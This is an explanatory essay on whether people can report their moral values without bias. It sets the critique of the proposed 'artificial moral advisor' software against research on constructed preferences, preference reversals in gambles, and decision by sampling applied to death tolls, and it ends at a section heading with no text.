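# Can people state their moral values free of bias? The view that moral preferences are constructed when asked

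## The claim that nobody can state their moral values free of bias

When people say what they think is right, they may be reporting a view they already held or forming one in order to answer. In the last decades of the twentieth century, research on decision making developed the second possibility into a serious theory, mostly through experiments on gambles and prices. In 2022, four researchers at the University of Edinburgh applied the theory to morality and concluded that a person can never state their true moral values free of bias. They were criticizing a proposed piece of software that asks users to enter their values and then advises them what to do.

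### Preferences, values and bias

A shopper in a supermarket thinks she ought to buy free-range eggs rather than cheaper ones from caged hens. This is a moral preference, a person's ordering of actions or outcomes by what they think ought to be done, as shown in their choices or answers. Her preference reflects a moral value, the welfare of animals. A moral value is a general consideration that a person treats as counting for or against actions. She will have several, and some will conflict with this one (she may also think she should not waste her family's money). If she picks up one carton and concludes that buying it would be wrong, she has made a moral judgment, a verdict on a particular case. Elicitation is any procedure for getting her to express these preferences, values or judgments, such as a survey question, a rating scale, an interview, or the choice at the shelf.

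The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that preference in the wider sense is central to moral philosophy, decision theory and economics, which analyse it differently. Moral preference is narrower than everyday preference. The shopper can prefer the taste of one egg and still think she ought to buy the other.

A working definition of bias is a systematic influence on a person's answer from something that person would not count as relevant. Suppose a green carton with a meadow on it draws a shopper towards one brand of eggs, though she would say, if asked, that the colour of a box has no bearing on how the hens live. The colour then biases her choice. Grabbing the wrong carton by accident is a mistake but not a bias, because it doesn't systematically favour any brand. Not knowing how caged hens live is ignorance, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in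 *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list alongside confusion and bias as a source of error in moral judgment. The definition depends on the person's own opinion of what is relevant, and some writers measure bias against other standards.

### Three umpires

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a passage from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires, the officials who rule on each pitch. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them. The second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

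Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of how people state their values. On the first view, values exist as body temperature does, and people read them as best they can, possibly with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly construct their values when asked about them.

The first two umpires hold the stored-value view, on which people already have preferences before they are asked and retrieve them, perhaps with error. The third holds the constructive view, on which people often form their preferences when asked, drawing on the situation, the options and whatever they remember. The idea of bias fits the first umpire's position best, because it assumes a true value that an answer can miss, just as a thermometer can read a degree above the actual temperature. If the second umpire is right, a sincere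 answer cannot be biased, and if the third is right, it is hard to say what the answer would be biased away from.

Tversky and Thaler thought the research they had reviewed fitted the third view best. Slovic agrees, but he writes only that people "often" construct preferences, and he has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no "master list" to read from when they make those choices. This doesn't imply that a shopper who has bought free-range eggs every week for ten years makes up her mind again each time.

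### The artificial moral advisor

The dispute matters in practice once somebody proposes a tool that starts from the values people state. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed one in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, which is also the source of the egg shopper. Their artificial moral advisor is software that would advise a user what to do according to moral criteria the user has entered. They describe a design and cite existing apps and decision aids as evidence that something like it could work.

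They start from the ways people fall short of their own standards. Someone may want to recycle an empty cup but not know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin go. Someone else may hold egalitarian principles but have racist intuitions that distort her judgments. People who judge well may still act badly because of weakness of will or, in one of the paper's examples, low blood glucose. The advisor mainly addresses the first two failings. The user tells it her moral criteria, and it gathers the relevant facts, models the situation and compares the options. It then names the option that best meets her criteria or ranks them all. A strict utilitarian's advisor would use only expected utility, while another user's might weigh that against religious criteria.

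The design borrows from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by way of an "ideal observer". This imaginary judge knows every non-moral fact, can bring all of them to mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the last three traits:

- Their advisor is disinterested: it favours no person or course of action unless the user instructs it to.
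- It is dispassionate, since no emotion enters its calculations.
- It is consistent, in that the same criteria applied to the same facts for the same kind of request give the same advice.

They drop Firth's idea that the observer's verdicts hold for everyone. Each piece of advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this."

Users would not have complete freedom. A pool of moral experts would set some baseline limits so that the software would not, for instance, advise killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu call these limits "moral filters". They accept that the software would be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. Experts could also prepare sets of criteria in advance. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is not sure what that requires in each case could choose the Catholic set.

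A user can revise what she first enters. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the advisor will move people towards reflective equilibrium, in which someone's principles and considered judgments fit together because she has adjusted each in light of the other. In their example, a user asks for advice on being altruistic in a utilitarian way, and the software recommends giving most of her income to charity. She is reluctant to give that much. She might come to think that substantial giving is a duty after all and settle on a third of her income, which would bring her closer to "narrow" equilibrium, within one moral outlook. Or she might decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a different outlook or a mixture. This would move her towards "wide" equilibrium, which people reach by weighing whole outlooks against each other.

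Still, the software is designed to correct bias that enters between a person's principles and her decisions, and it takes the principles themselves as given. Giubilini and Savulescu recognize that many people have no moral theory to type in, so they propose that the software ask the user what she considers appropriate in various circumstances and work out a set of rules from her replies. But people certainly differ in their values, they write, "even if they cannot clearly formulate them". This is the first umpire's position, that the values already exist and the person needs help identifying them.

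People who build such systems still refer to the proposal. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor made of several large language models (the kind of AI that runs chatbots) and treats the proposal as the foundational model of the field.

### The reply from moral psychology

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that the design does not suit the way human minds work. One of their objections is that people's moral values change, sometimes gradually and sometimes within minutes, as in their example of someone watching a video of George Floyd's murder. A user could update her settings, but she would have trouble saying exactly when her values had changed, and she might act on outdated advice before she made the update.

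A defender of stored values can accept all of that. Body temperature changes too, and the cure is to measure it more often.

In their central passage, Liu and colleagues make the more radical claim that a person is at "no point in time" so "free" of "biases" and other cognitive constraints that she could accurately enter her "true" moral values when she configures the advisor. They say the same of her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about which values she should have. They reason from current models of learning that two systems for computing value interact to produce judgments. One attaches learned values directly to actions, while the other estimates an action's value from its expected outcomes. The influence of each varies with incentives, experience, time, goals and task complexity, so the same brain can judge similar or even structurally identical cases differently. On this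 account, people's values are "(re)constructed as necessary given their environment and available options".

The original puts quotation marks around "free", "biases" and "true", which leaves some doubt about how much it denies. It may mean that a person has true values but can never see them without bias, or that she has no true values. The phrase "no reference of true moral values", in a one-page summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues, suggests the second reading.

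Liu and colleagues also anticipate the reply that an advisor's whole purpose is to reduce this instability. They answer that the instability comes from how minds represent events. A mental picture of an event is always simpler than the event, so a person can picture the same event in several ways, each emphasizing different features, and no objective standard makes one picture better than the rest. They argue that external software does not change this. They also don't want to eliminate the variation, because people need it to respond to new and complicated social situations. An advisor that accommodated it would have to learn how each user's priorities shift in every situation where she might consult it, and they think a system that could do this might as well count as artificial general intelligence.

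Later writers sometimes repeat the criticism more loosely. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports it as an objection to assuming "stable and universally applicable" principles. But Giubilini and Savulescu let users bring different principles, within the limits set by the filters. In the central passage, Liu and colleagues doubt that any one user has a stable set of principles to bring.

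### The argument in steps

Liu and colleagues argue in running prose. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, and they might divide the argument differently.

1. The processes that produce moral judgments shift in their balance with time and context.
2. This is as true when a person configures an advisor as at any other time.
3. So there is no moment at which she can accurately report her true moral values.
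4. People rebuild their moral values and preferences as they need them, from their surroundings and the options available.
5. So a fixed set of values, entered in advance, will not track the user.

The third and fourth steps don't quite fit together. "Accurately report" suggests that a value already exists and that the report can get it wrong, which is the first umpire's view, while the fourth step takes the third umpire's view. The steps also need different kinds of evidence, so strong support for one may not settle the next.

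Experiments can test whether moral judgments shift with context by holding fixed everything that people regard as morally relevant, changing something else and checking whether the verdicts change. The cases must be moral ones. Liu and colleagues say that the two valuation systems are not specifically moral, so applying findings from gambling or reward-learning tasks to moral judgment requires a further assumption. If two groups read different wordings, a difference between their average answers shows that wording matters, but not how many individuals would have changed their answer. Showing that the balance between the two systems has changed also requires evidence about the mental process, beyond a change in verdicts.

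Evidence about judgments on concrete cases may not extend to configuring an advisor, because the user has to say how much fairness or animal welfare counts in general, without a particular choice in front of her. The relevant studies would vary the wording, order or timing of questions about values as such. Their results are hard to predict. Answering in a quiet moment, away from any real decision, might protect her answer from distraction, or the lack of concrete options might make it depend more on whatever happens to come to mind.

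Even if context always influences people's answers, whether they can report their moral values accurately depends on how large that influence is. Something always influences a thermometer too, but a reading that is off by a tenth of a degree is accurate enough for most purposes. Researchers therefore have to measure how large the effect of context is compared with the differences between people, and how much of it remains when the same person answers repeatedly. Concluding that no report is accurate also requires an account of what a "true" value would be, which no experiment can supply on its own.

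Evidence that people construct their preferences has to rule out noisy memory, because a person who retrieves a stored value imperfectly will also give varying answers. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, point out that calling a preference "constructed" can mean that it is sensitive to context or that the person calculates it while judging. Researchers can test sensitivity by changing the context and seeing whether the answers change. To show calculation, they need evidence about what happens between the question and the answer. Warren and colleagues think the better question is to what degree people calculate a given preference.

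Testing the conclusion about tracking the user requires studies over time, in which people state their values, wait, and then face decisions to which those values apply. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the advice with. If the advisor's recommendation differs from what the user thinks on the day, Liu and colleagues can say that her entered values have failed to track her. Giubilini and Savulescu would expect such differences, because they designed the advisor to correct judgments that people make in haste. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know whether the user stands by the recommendation or her own judgment once she has seen both. The word "fixed" also matters, because Giubilini and Savulescu's design allows the software to ask the user which criteria she wants to apply on a specific occasion.

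## What it means for a preference to be constructed

Economists traditionally assume that people already have preferences and that their choices reveal them. From the late 1960s, psychologists found pairs of gambles that are hard to reconcile with this assumption, because the same person ranks them differently depending on how an experimenter asks. The experiments behind the constructive view concern money and chance, so how far their results apply to moral preferences depends on why the ranking changes.

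### Invariance

A rational preference is supposed to be invariant in two ways. Description invariance means that a preference should not change when only the wording of the options changes. If a shopper prefers a box of eggs when its label reads "80% free-range", she should still prefer it when the label reads "20% from caged hens". A framing effect, on moral questions or any others, violates description invariance. Procedure invariance means that a preference should not change when someone asks for it in a different but equivalent way. If the shopper would pick the free-range box over another at the same price, she should also be willing to pay more for it.

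Slovic compares a stored preference with weight to explain why it should pass both tests. A grocer who wants to know which of two bags of flour is heavier can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each one separately on a sliding scale. The two methods agree because each bag has its weight before anyone weighs it. Similarly, if a preference exists before people are asked about it, asking only measures it. The measurement may contain some random error, but random error would not systematically favour one option when people choose and the other when they name a price.

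Invariance also matters to economists because they often describe a person as maximizing utility, which means acting as if she gave every option a number and chose the one with the highest. If her ranking of the options depends on the wording or the method of asking, no single set of numbers will describe her preferences.

### Two bets in a casino

In 1968 Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people attend to different features of a gamble in different tasks. When people rated how attractive a gamble was, or chose between two gambles, they went mostly by the chances of winning and losing. When they named a price for a gamble, they went mostly by the amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that they could therefore design a pair of gambles such that people would choose one and put a higher price on the other. They tried this in several studies, including one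 on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where a typical pair looked like this (a chip was worth 25 cents):

| Bet | Probability of winning | Amount won | Probability of losing | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

The P bet offers a high probability of a small win, and the $ bet offers a low probability of a large one. Both have an expected value of 9 chips, since (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 for the P bet and (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 for the $ bet.

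Each gambler first chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price she would sell each one for. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they set a higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. This is a preference reversal, because they ranked the P bet first when choosing and the $ bet first when pricing.

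About half the group chose the $ bet, and the figures imply that roughly 89% of them also priced it higher. Knowing which bet someone had chosen barely helped predict which one she would price higher. That is hard to explain if both answers are noisy readings of one stored preference, because the group split about evenly when choosing but overwhelmingly favoured the $ bet when pricing.

Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without gambling. Gray breaks the process into three trades in the lecture slides *Preference Reversal*. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but says the $ bet is worth 12 chips to her and the P bet 8. A trader sells her the $ bet for 12 chips. He then offers to swap it for the P bet, and she agrees because she prefers that one. Finally, he buys the P bet back for 8 chips. She now has no bet and 4 fewer chips, and he can start again. Economists call such a person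 a money pump. According to Slovic, some participants stuck to their answers and let the experimenters use them as money pumps.

### Attempts to get rid of the reversals

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible objections to the earlier studies that would have made the reversals irrelevant to economics. Participants might have lacked a reason to think hard, so Grether and Plott paid them. The experiments also tested whether participants named high prices as a bargaining tactic. Economists ran the sessions in case participants had behaved oddly because psychologists were in charge, but the reversals persisted despite all these precautions.

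In 1982, another economist, Reilly, increased the possible losses and put the money on a desk in front of each participant. He saw somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number. In 1986, Knez and Smith let people trade the bets in an experimental market and still found reversals.

Slovic reports that two research teams, Chu and Chu (1990) and Grether and Cox (1996, *The preference reversal phenomenon*), finally eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Grether and Cox reduced the incidence of reversals. Collins and James argue that the method of asking and a random element in people's choices can together account for reversals. Their explanation gives noise a larger role than Slovic's does but keeps the method of asking as part of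 the cause.

The market results show that people can learn to answer consistently about gambles, but only when they quickly lose money for being inconsistent. This may not generalize to moral values, because someone who ranks honesty above kindness in one conversation and below it in the next seldom faces a similar penalty.

### Finding the source of the inconsistency

A reversal can come from either of two faults. One is a failure of procedure invariance, in which the price a person states for a bet is not worth the same to her as the bet. The other is intransitivity, which means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each stated price were equal in value to its bet, a reversal would have to involve intransitivity. She would prefer the P bet to the $ bet, value the $ bet the same as its price, prefer that price to the lower price she stated for the P bet, and value that lower price the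 same as the P bet.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated the two faults by adding a sum of cash. Take a participant who chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $7 (the figures are only for illustration). The experimenters picked a sum between the two prices, say $5, and looked at whether she preferred each bet to the cash. Her answers allow four diagnoses:

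| $ bet or $5? | P bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $ bet | Takes the cash | Her choices run in a circle |
| Takes the cash | Takes the cash | She overpriced the $ bet |
| Takes the $ bet | Takes the P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| Takes the cash | Takes the P bet | She did both |

Between 40% and 50% of the responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only about 10% of those reversals came from intransitive choices, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributes, especially for choices between delayed payments, but the result made it hard to attribute reversals mainly to intransitive choices.

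Slovic warns against concluding that choices show the true preference and prices distort it. "Overpricing" means only that a person's price for the $ bet is too high compared with her choices, and one could equally say that her choices undervalue the bet compared with her prices. Someone who thinks values are stored can still insist that one method measures those values correctly and the other is biased, but they need a reason, apart from the answers themselves, to say which.

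### Why the method changes the answer

Tversky and colleagues explain most of the reversals by scale compatibility, which means that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and winnings are both in dollars, so a person naming a price gives the winnings extra weight. She may start from the amount she could win and adjust it down for the odds, usually by too little. Converting a probability into dollars also takes extra mental work, which may further reduce the weight she gives the odds. A choice doesn't require an answer in dollars, so the winnings don't get this extra weight.

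If matching units cause reversals, reversals should become less common when the prizes aren't money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky offered bets on prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Since many reversals remained, matching units are probably not the only cause.

Preferences should also reverse when the options involve no chance. Tversky and colleagues asked people about two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. But when people named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% named a higher sum for the later one.

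Schkade and Johnson used a computer program to record how long each person looked at the payoffs and the probabilities while answering. People who produced reversals spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Among those who did not, the share differed little.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a related effect in a choice much closer to morality, between two road-safety programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four cost and casualty figures missing, and had to fill it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. The researchers could infer a choice from the answer. For example, the programme that saved more lives cost $55 million, so someone who thought it equal to the other only at a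 lower cost would presumably reject it at $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that choosing encourages people to pick the option that is better on the most important feature, which is easy to do and justify, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade off lives against money. The comparison is between groups, so it can't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. Irwin and colleagues tested this by asking the same people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer and to put a cash value on each. They found that 41% of respondents chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that a choice calls for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler.

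### How much is stored

These experiments count against the idea that people carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. They leave open how much people do carry. (The question is about psychology. Constructivism in ethics, a theory of what makes moral claims true, is a separate matter.)

On a strong constructive view, before people are asked a question, they have nothing stored in their minds that bears on the answer. The third umpire's remark, taken literally, suggests this view. On a moderate view, people store basic values and build specific preferences from them when needed.

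The reversals support only the moderate view. Gamblers in Las Vegas already wanted more chips and better odds of winning them before the experimenter asked. The method of asking changed how much weight they gave to the size of the win relative to the odds. Similarly, people presumably cared about lives and public money before anyone asked them about road safety. Even David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes as suggesting that "there exists nothing to be maximized", goes on to say that people have many goals. He means that the goals have no common measure, so there may be no single quantity for a decision to maximize.

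Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?* describes the range of positions. At one end is a philosophy of articulated values, which holds that people have worked-out answers to almost any question about what they value and a researcher only has to ask properly. At the other is a philosophy of basic values, which holds that people have ready answers to the most familiar questions and must derive the rest from a few general values. Even on this second view, people already hold some values before they are asked. A later chapter, *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), starts from the observation that people can't know what they want in all possible situations. They have to infer it from their more basic values, and they look for cues in surroundings that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative.

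The difference matters for the claim that nobody can report their true moral values. On the strong view, there are no such values to report. On the moderate view, the egg shopper can say quite accurately that she cares about animal welfare and about not wasting her family's money. She will have trouble saying how much one matters relative to the other, because she may never have decided, and any figure she gives will depend partly on how the question is asked. The argument by Liu and colleagues is therefore much stronger against software that needs exact weights than against software that needs only a list of things its user cares about.

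### Preferences behind the answers

Some researchers accept that answers change with the method of asking but think people have more stable underlying values than the constructive view allows. In *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) studied how the whole ranking of a large set of gambles changes with the type of response. They also compared people's choices between apartments with their ratings of how attractive each one was. In their theory, people switch strategies between tasks or give the features different weights, while the value they attach to each level of a feature stays the same. For example, a tenant might always feel the same way about a given rent but give rent more weight when choosing an apartment than when rating one.

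This is evidence of something stable if the model is right, since the researchers use the model to infer the underlying values from the answers. It is also close to the moderate view. But it offers only limited reassurance to anyone who wants to collect moral values, because people often disagree about the weights. Most people think fairness and saving lives are both good, but they disagree about which should give way when the two conflict.

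Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit the reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but may not know them at first, and discover them through practice, incentives and feedback. Inconsistent answers would then be a sign of inexperience. The market experiments fit this well, since reversals became rarer as people repeated the task and lost money on their mistakes.

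But they fit the constructive view equally well. People who lose money through inconsistency have a reason to settle on some ordering and remember it, whether or not they had it beforehand. A better test would give people different early experiences and compare the orderings they settle on. If each person is discovering a preference she already had, her early experiences should not change the ordering she reaches, but they may change it if she is constructing one.

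Itamar Simonson made a related case in 2008 for what he called inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things that a person may not yet have come across. A shopper may buy the medium pillow because it sits between the soft one and the firm one on the shelf, so her choice depends largely on the context. But after sleeping on it for a week, she will know whether it suits her neck, and that doesn't depend on how the shelf was arranged.

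James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that a preference can be both constructed and stable. If someone builds her preference from the same materials in the same way each time, she will keep giving the same answer without having stored it. Stability alone is therefore not evidence of an inherent preference. Simonson's argument works best for things like pillows, where a sore neck doesn't depend on how the question was asked. It is less clear what the equivalent of a sore neck would be in a moral case. Guilt is a candidate, but what people feel guilty about depends partly on the moral beliefs they already have.

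### Experience and time

A constructed preference may still last. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) suggest that consumers construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them and rely on more settled ones as they gain experience. In their example, a first-time parent doesn't know whether a heavy stroller is reassuringly solid or just a nuisance, but a parent who has owned a heavy one is certain that she wants a light one.

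To study the change from the beginning, Hoeffler and Ariely needed something nobody had preferences about, so they used unpleasant noises. Their 84 participants could earn points by listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. During the warm-up, some only read descriptions of the sounds, some also heard them, some made easy choices in which one option was plainly better, and some made hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone then chose one sound from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new sounds, and finally rated all ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often participants had chosen the sound they later rated lower.

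They conclude that hard choices made preferences more stable, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the planned comparisons, the total number of inconsistencies did not differ significantly between the groups. Three groups became more consistent as they made more choices. The group that had started with hard choices showed no significant trend, which fits the idea that its members had already settled their preferences. The result for confidence was clearer. People who had started with easy choices expressed much stronger preferences than those who had started with hard ones, but were no more consistent. A person's certainty about what she prefers may reflect how easy her past choices were.

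In another of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. In 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six, they didn't pick the oven in the set that they later rated highest. Picking at random would have missed it about two-thirds of the time, so the students began little better than chance. The last six choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so they would probably have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences had simply been drifting.

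Hoeffler and Ariely point out that experience can also change what people prefer. Most people who take up beer start out liking the lighter, sweeter kinds and come to prefer bitter ones. This is a problem for the idea that people discover their preferences. If every change of taste counts as discovering a taste that was there all along, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the idea.

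Other constructed preferences disappear quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute. The students then chose between a job with better pay and holidays and one with a shorter commute and a private office. When they rated the features again immediately afterwards, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they had picked. A week later, their desirability ratings had returned roughly to where they started. In a second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift faded within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that had chosen the better-paid job from the original pair.

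These shifts were also milder than the reversals with gambles. On average, the students' choices agreed with their initial ratings, and deciding widened the existing gap between the options. Simon and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the advantages of one option so that they can decide with confidence, and that the exaggeration then fades, leaving them free for the next decision.

The return to the starting point is weaker evidence for a stored preference than it looks, because the first and last questionnaires used the same wording, while the middle one tied each feature to a named company. Students who constructed their answers anew each time could still have given similar ratings to identical questions. The students also rated how important each aspect of a job was, which is more like stating a value than rating a particular office is. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance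 rating of the aspects that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 when the students decided, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later.

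## How the mind could produce a moral preference on the spot

Liu and colleagues draw on two theories of how people might form moral preferences when asked for them. For the claim that people reconstruct their values from their environment and options, they cite two papers on decision by sampling, the theory that an item's value is its rank among the comparison items that come to mind or are in view. For the claim that judgments shift over time, they cite research on how people learn from reward. Neither theory was originally about morality. Some moral psychologists favour a third account, in which people hold lasting moral beliefs and the context determines which ones they apply.

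### Value as a rank

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, start from the finding that people are good at telling two stimuli apart but bad at judging the size of either one. Someone can easily hear which of two tones is louder but struggles to say how loud it is. Stewart and colleagues suppose that people value things the same way. On their theory, people value £50 by comparing it with a few other amounts they call to mind and counting how often £50 is larger, and they have no lasting internal scale on which £50 has a fixed place.

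The value of an item is then

r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of items in the sample, including the one under consideration, and R is that item's rank counting up from the smallest. If there are no ties, r is the share of comparisons that the item wins.

Suppose a survey asks how good a policy is that would save 40 lives, and the respondent thinks of four death tolls from the news:

| Death tolls that come to mind | All five numbers in order | R | Value of saving 40 lives |
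|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 20 | 1, 3, 5, 20, **40** | 5 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| 20, 60, 200, 500 | 20, **40**, 60, 200, 500 | 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A respondent who has been reading about road accidents might draw the first sample, and one who has been reading about earthquakes might draw the second. The policy saves 40 people either way. Only the order of the numbers affects the score, so the policy would still score 0.25 if the largest toll in the second sample were five million.

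Stewart and colleagues say that people construct a value "online" each time they consider an option. The value can vary because the other amounts in view change, because the amounts in memory change, or because chance affects which memories come up. The variation from chance shrinks as the person makes more comparisons. Suppose someone judges a death toll of 40 by the share of sampled memories in which the toll was lower. If 40 is larger than half of all the tolls she remembers, her answers will average 0.5. With random draws, their standard deviation is √(0.25/n) for n comparisons, which is 0.25 for four comparisons and 0.05 for a hundred. Someone who drew on a hundred memories would therefore give almost the same answer every time without having stored it. But extra comparisons would not correct a bias in the memories she draws on, such as one caused by a week of earthquake news.

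The theory also explains some well-known findings about how people value money. Stewart and colleagues looked at a year of payments into accounts at a large British bank and found many small payments and few large ones. Doubling a payment from £500 to £1,000 therefore less than doubles the number of payments it exceeds, so £1,000 should feel less than twice as good as £500. Small payments out of the accounts were even more common. A loss therefore ranks higher among losses than a gain of the same size ranks among gains, which would explain why people mind losing £100 more than they enjoy receiving it.

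### Why a brain might use ranks

Bhui and Gershman (2018), in *Decision by Sampling Implements Efficient Coding of Psychoeconomic Functions*, argue that ranking makes good use of the brain's limited capacity. Suppose part of the brain has only five levels of response for representing death tolls, and most of the tolls a person hears about are below 20 while a few are in the thousands. If the levels divided the range from 0 to 5,000 evenly, almost every event would fall in the lowest one, and the brain would respond identically to two deaths and to twenty. The brain would do better if each level covered a fifth of the events, so that an event's level showed roughly where it ranks.

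The formal version uses mutual information, a measure of how much a response y reveals about a stimulus x:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

H(y) measures how unpredictable the response is, and H(y|x) measures how unpredictable it remains once the stimulus is known. In a system without noise, H(y|x) is zero, so the response carries the most information when H(y) is largest, which happens when every response is equally common. Replacing each stimulus with the share of stimuli that fall below it makes every response equally common.

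People can draw only a few memories, so their estimate of an item's rank is noisy. Bhui and Gershman show that blurring the comparisons recovers some of the lost efficiency. With blurring, 40 against 38 counts as slightly more than half a win, and 40 against 3 counts as nearly a whole win. The distance between items then matters, and an item's value depends partly on where it lies between the smallest and largest items. Bhui and Gershman use this to explain Parducci and Wedell's earlier finding that a lopsided set of comparison items affects ratings more when the rating scale has fewer categories. If moral ratings behave similarly, a lopsided set would affect ratings of importance more on a three-point scale than on a hundred-point scale.

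Some evidence suggests that people handle numbers this way. In *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, decision by sampling gave the best account of how people judged numbers of items, though people adapted to the numbers around them less well than an optimal system would.

Bhui and Gershman mean efficiency at telling amounts apart, which is no reason to think that 40 lives matter less after an earthquake. A brain that devotes most of its capacity to common, small numbers may be badly suited to weighing rare, large ones.

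### Death tolls

The closest moral test of the theory is a 2009 study by Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara of how people react to numbers of deaths. According to *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016), they first estimated which death tolls people are likely to have in memory. They collected the actual tolls of natural and industrial disasters, counted how many news headlines reported each number of deaths, and asked participants to recall deadly events and estimate how many people had died. All three distributions had the same general shape, with many small tolls and few large ones, although large disasters were overrepresented in the headlines.

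This shape would explain why people become less sensitive to additional deaths as the total rises. Olivola (British Academy Review, 2010) observes that a rise from 10 deaths to 20 seems huge, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 seems trivial. If people judge a death toll by its rank among the events they remember, the first rise moves it past many of those events and the second past hardly any.

It would also explain why people gamble with lives. If 200 deaths feel less than twice as bad as 100, an even chance of 200 deaths or none looks better than 100 certain deaths. Olivola and Sagara found that they could alter people's willingness to take such risks by changing the death tolls those people saw. They also surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States, and found that sensitivity to additional deaths fell off more sharply in Japan and the United States, where large disasters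 are rarer, as the theory predicts. The experiment is better evidence than the survey, because these countries differ in many other ways.

An older explanation attributes the numbing to perception. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) compares it to the way people find it harder to notice a change in a physical stimulus as the stimulus gets stronger. If the numbing followed a universal law of this kind, there would be no reason to expect it to differ between countries, or between people who have just seen different death tolls. Olivola and Sagara found such differences, so their results favour sampling.

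Other results are harder to reconcile with the sampling theory. An item's rank can never go down as the item gets larger, so 1,000 deaths should always be at least as shocking as 100. But in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 25 people read headlines about lives at risk while in a brain scanner, and their neural responses declined as the number of people at risk in their own country rose. For lives abroad, the responses were strongest at moderate numbers. In the *Compassion Fade* studies, sympathy and donations were greatest for a single child in need. Nine experiments in *The Risks We Dread* suggest that dread peaks when a threat would kill about as many people as there are in a typical social circle, perhaps 100 to 150. One explanation considered in that paper is that groups of this size come to mind most easily when people imagine a large group. This explanation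 is closer to the sampling theory than it first appears.

People also have to choose what to rank by. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* reports that donations after natural disasters depended on how many people had died, not on how many survivors needed help. Donors may have ranked the disasters by death toll, but decision by sampling doesn't explain why they would choose that number when their money could only help survivors.

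Most of this research measures shock, sympathy or willingness to pay, which are not quite moral preferences. Someone can be less shocked by the thousandth death than by the tenth and still believe that both lives count equally. Olivola describes the usual reactions as violating the idea that every life is equally important, but reactions can violate that idea only if people hold it. Dickert and Slovic (2011) make a similar distinction in *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions*, noting that researchers often regard people's core values as relatively stable, while the trade-offs between those values are often ill-defined.

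### A test that went against the theory

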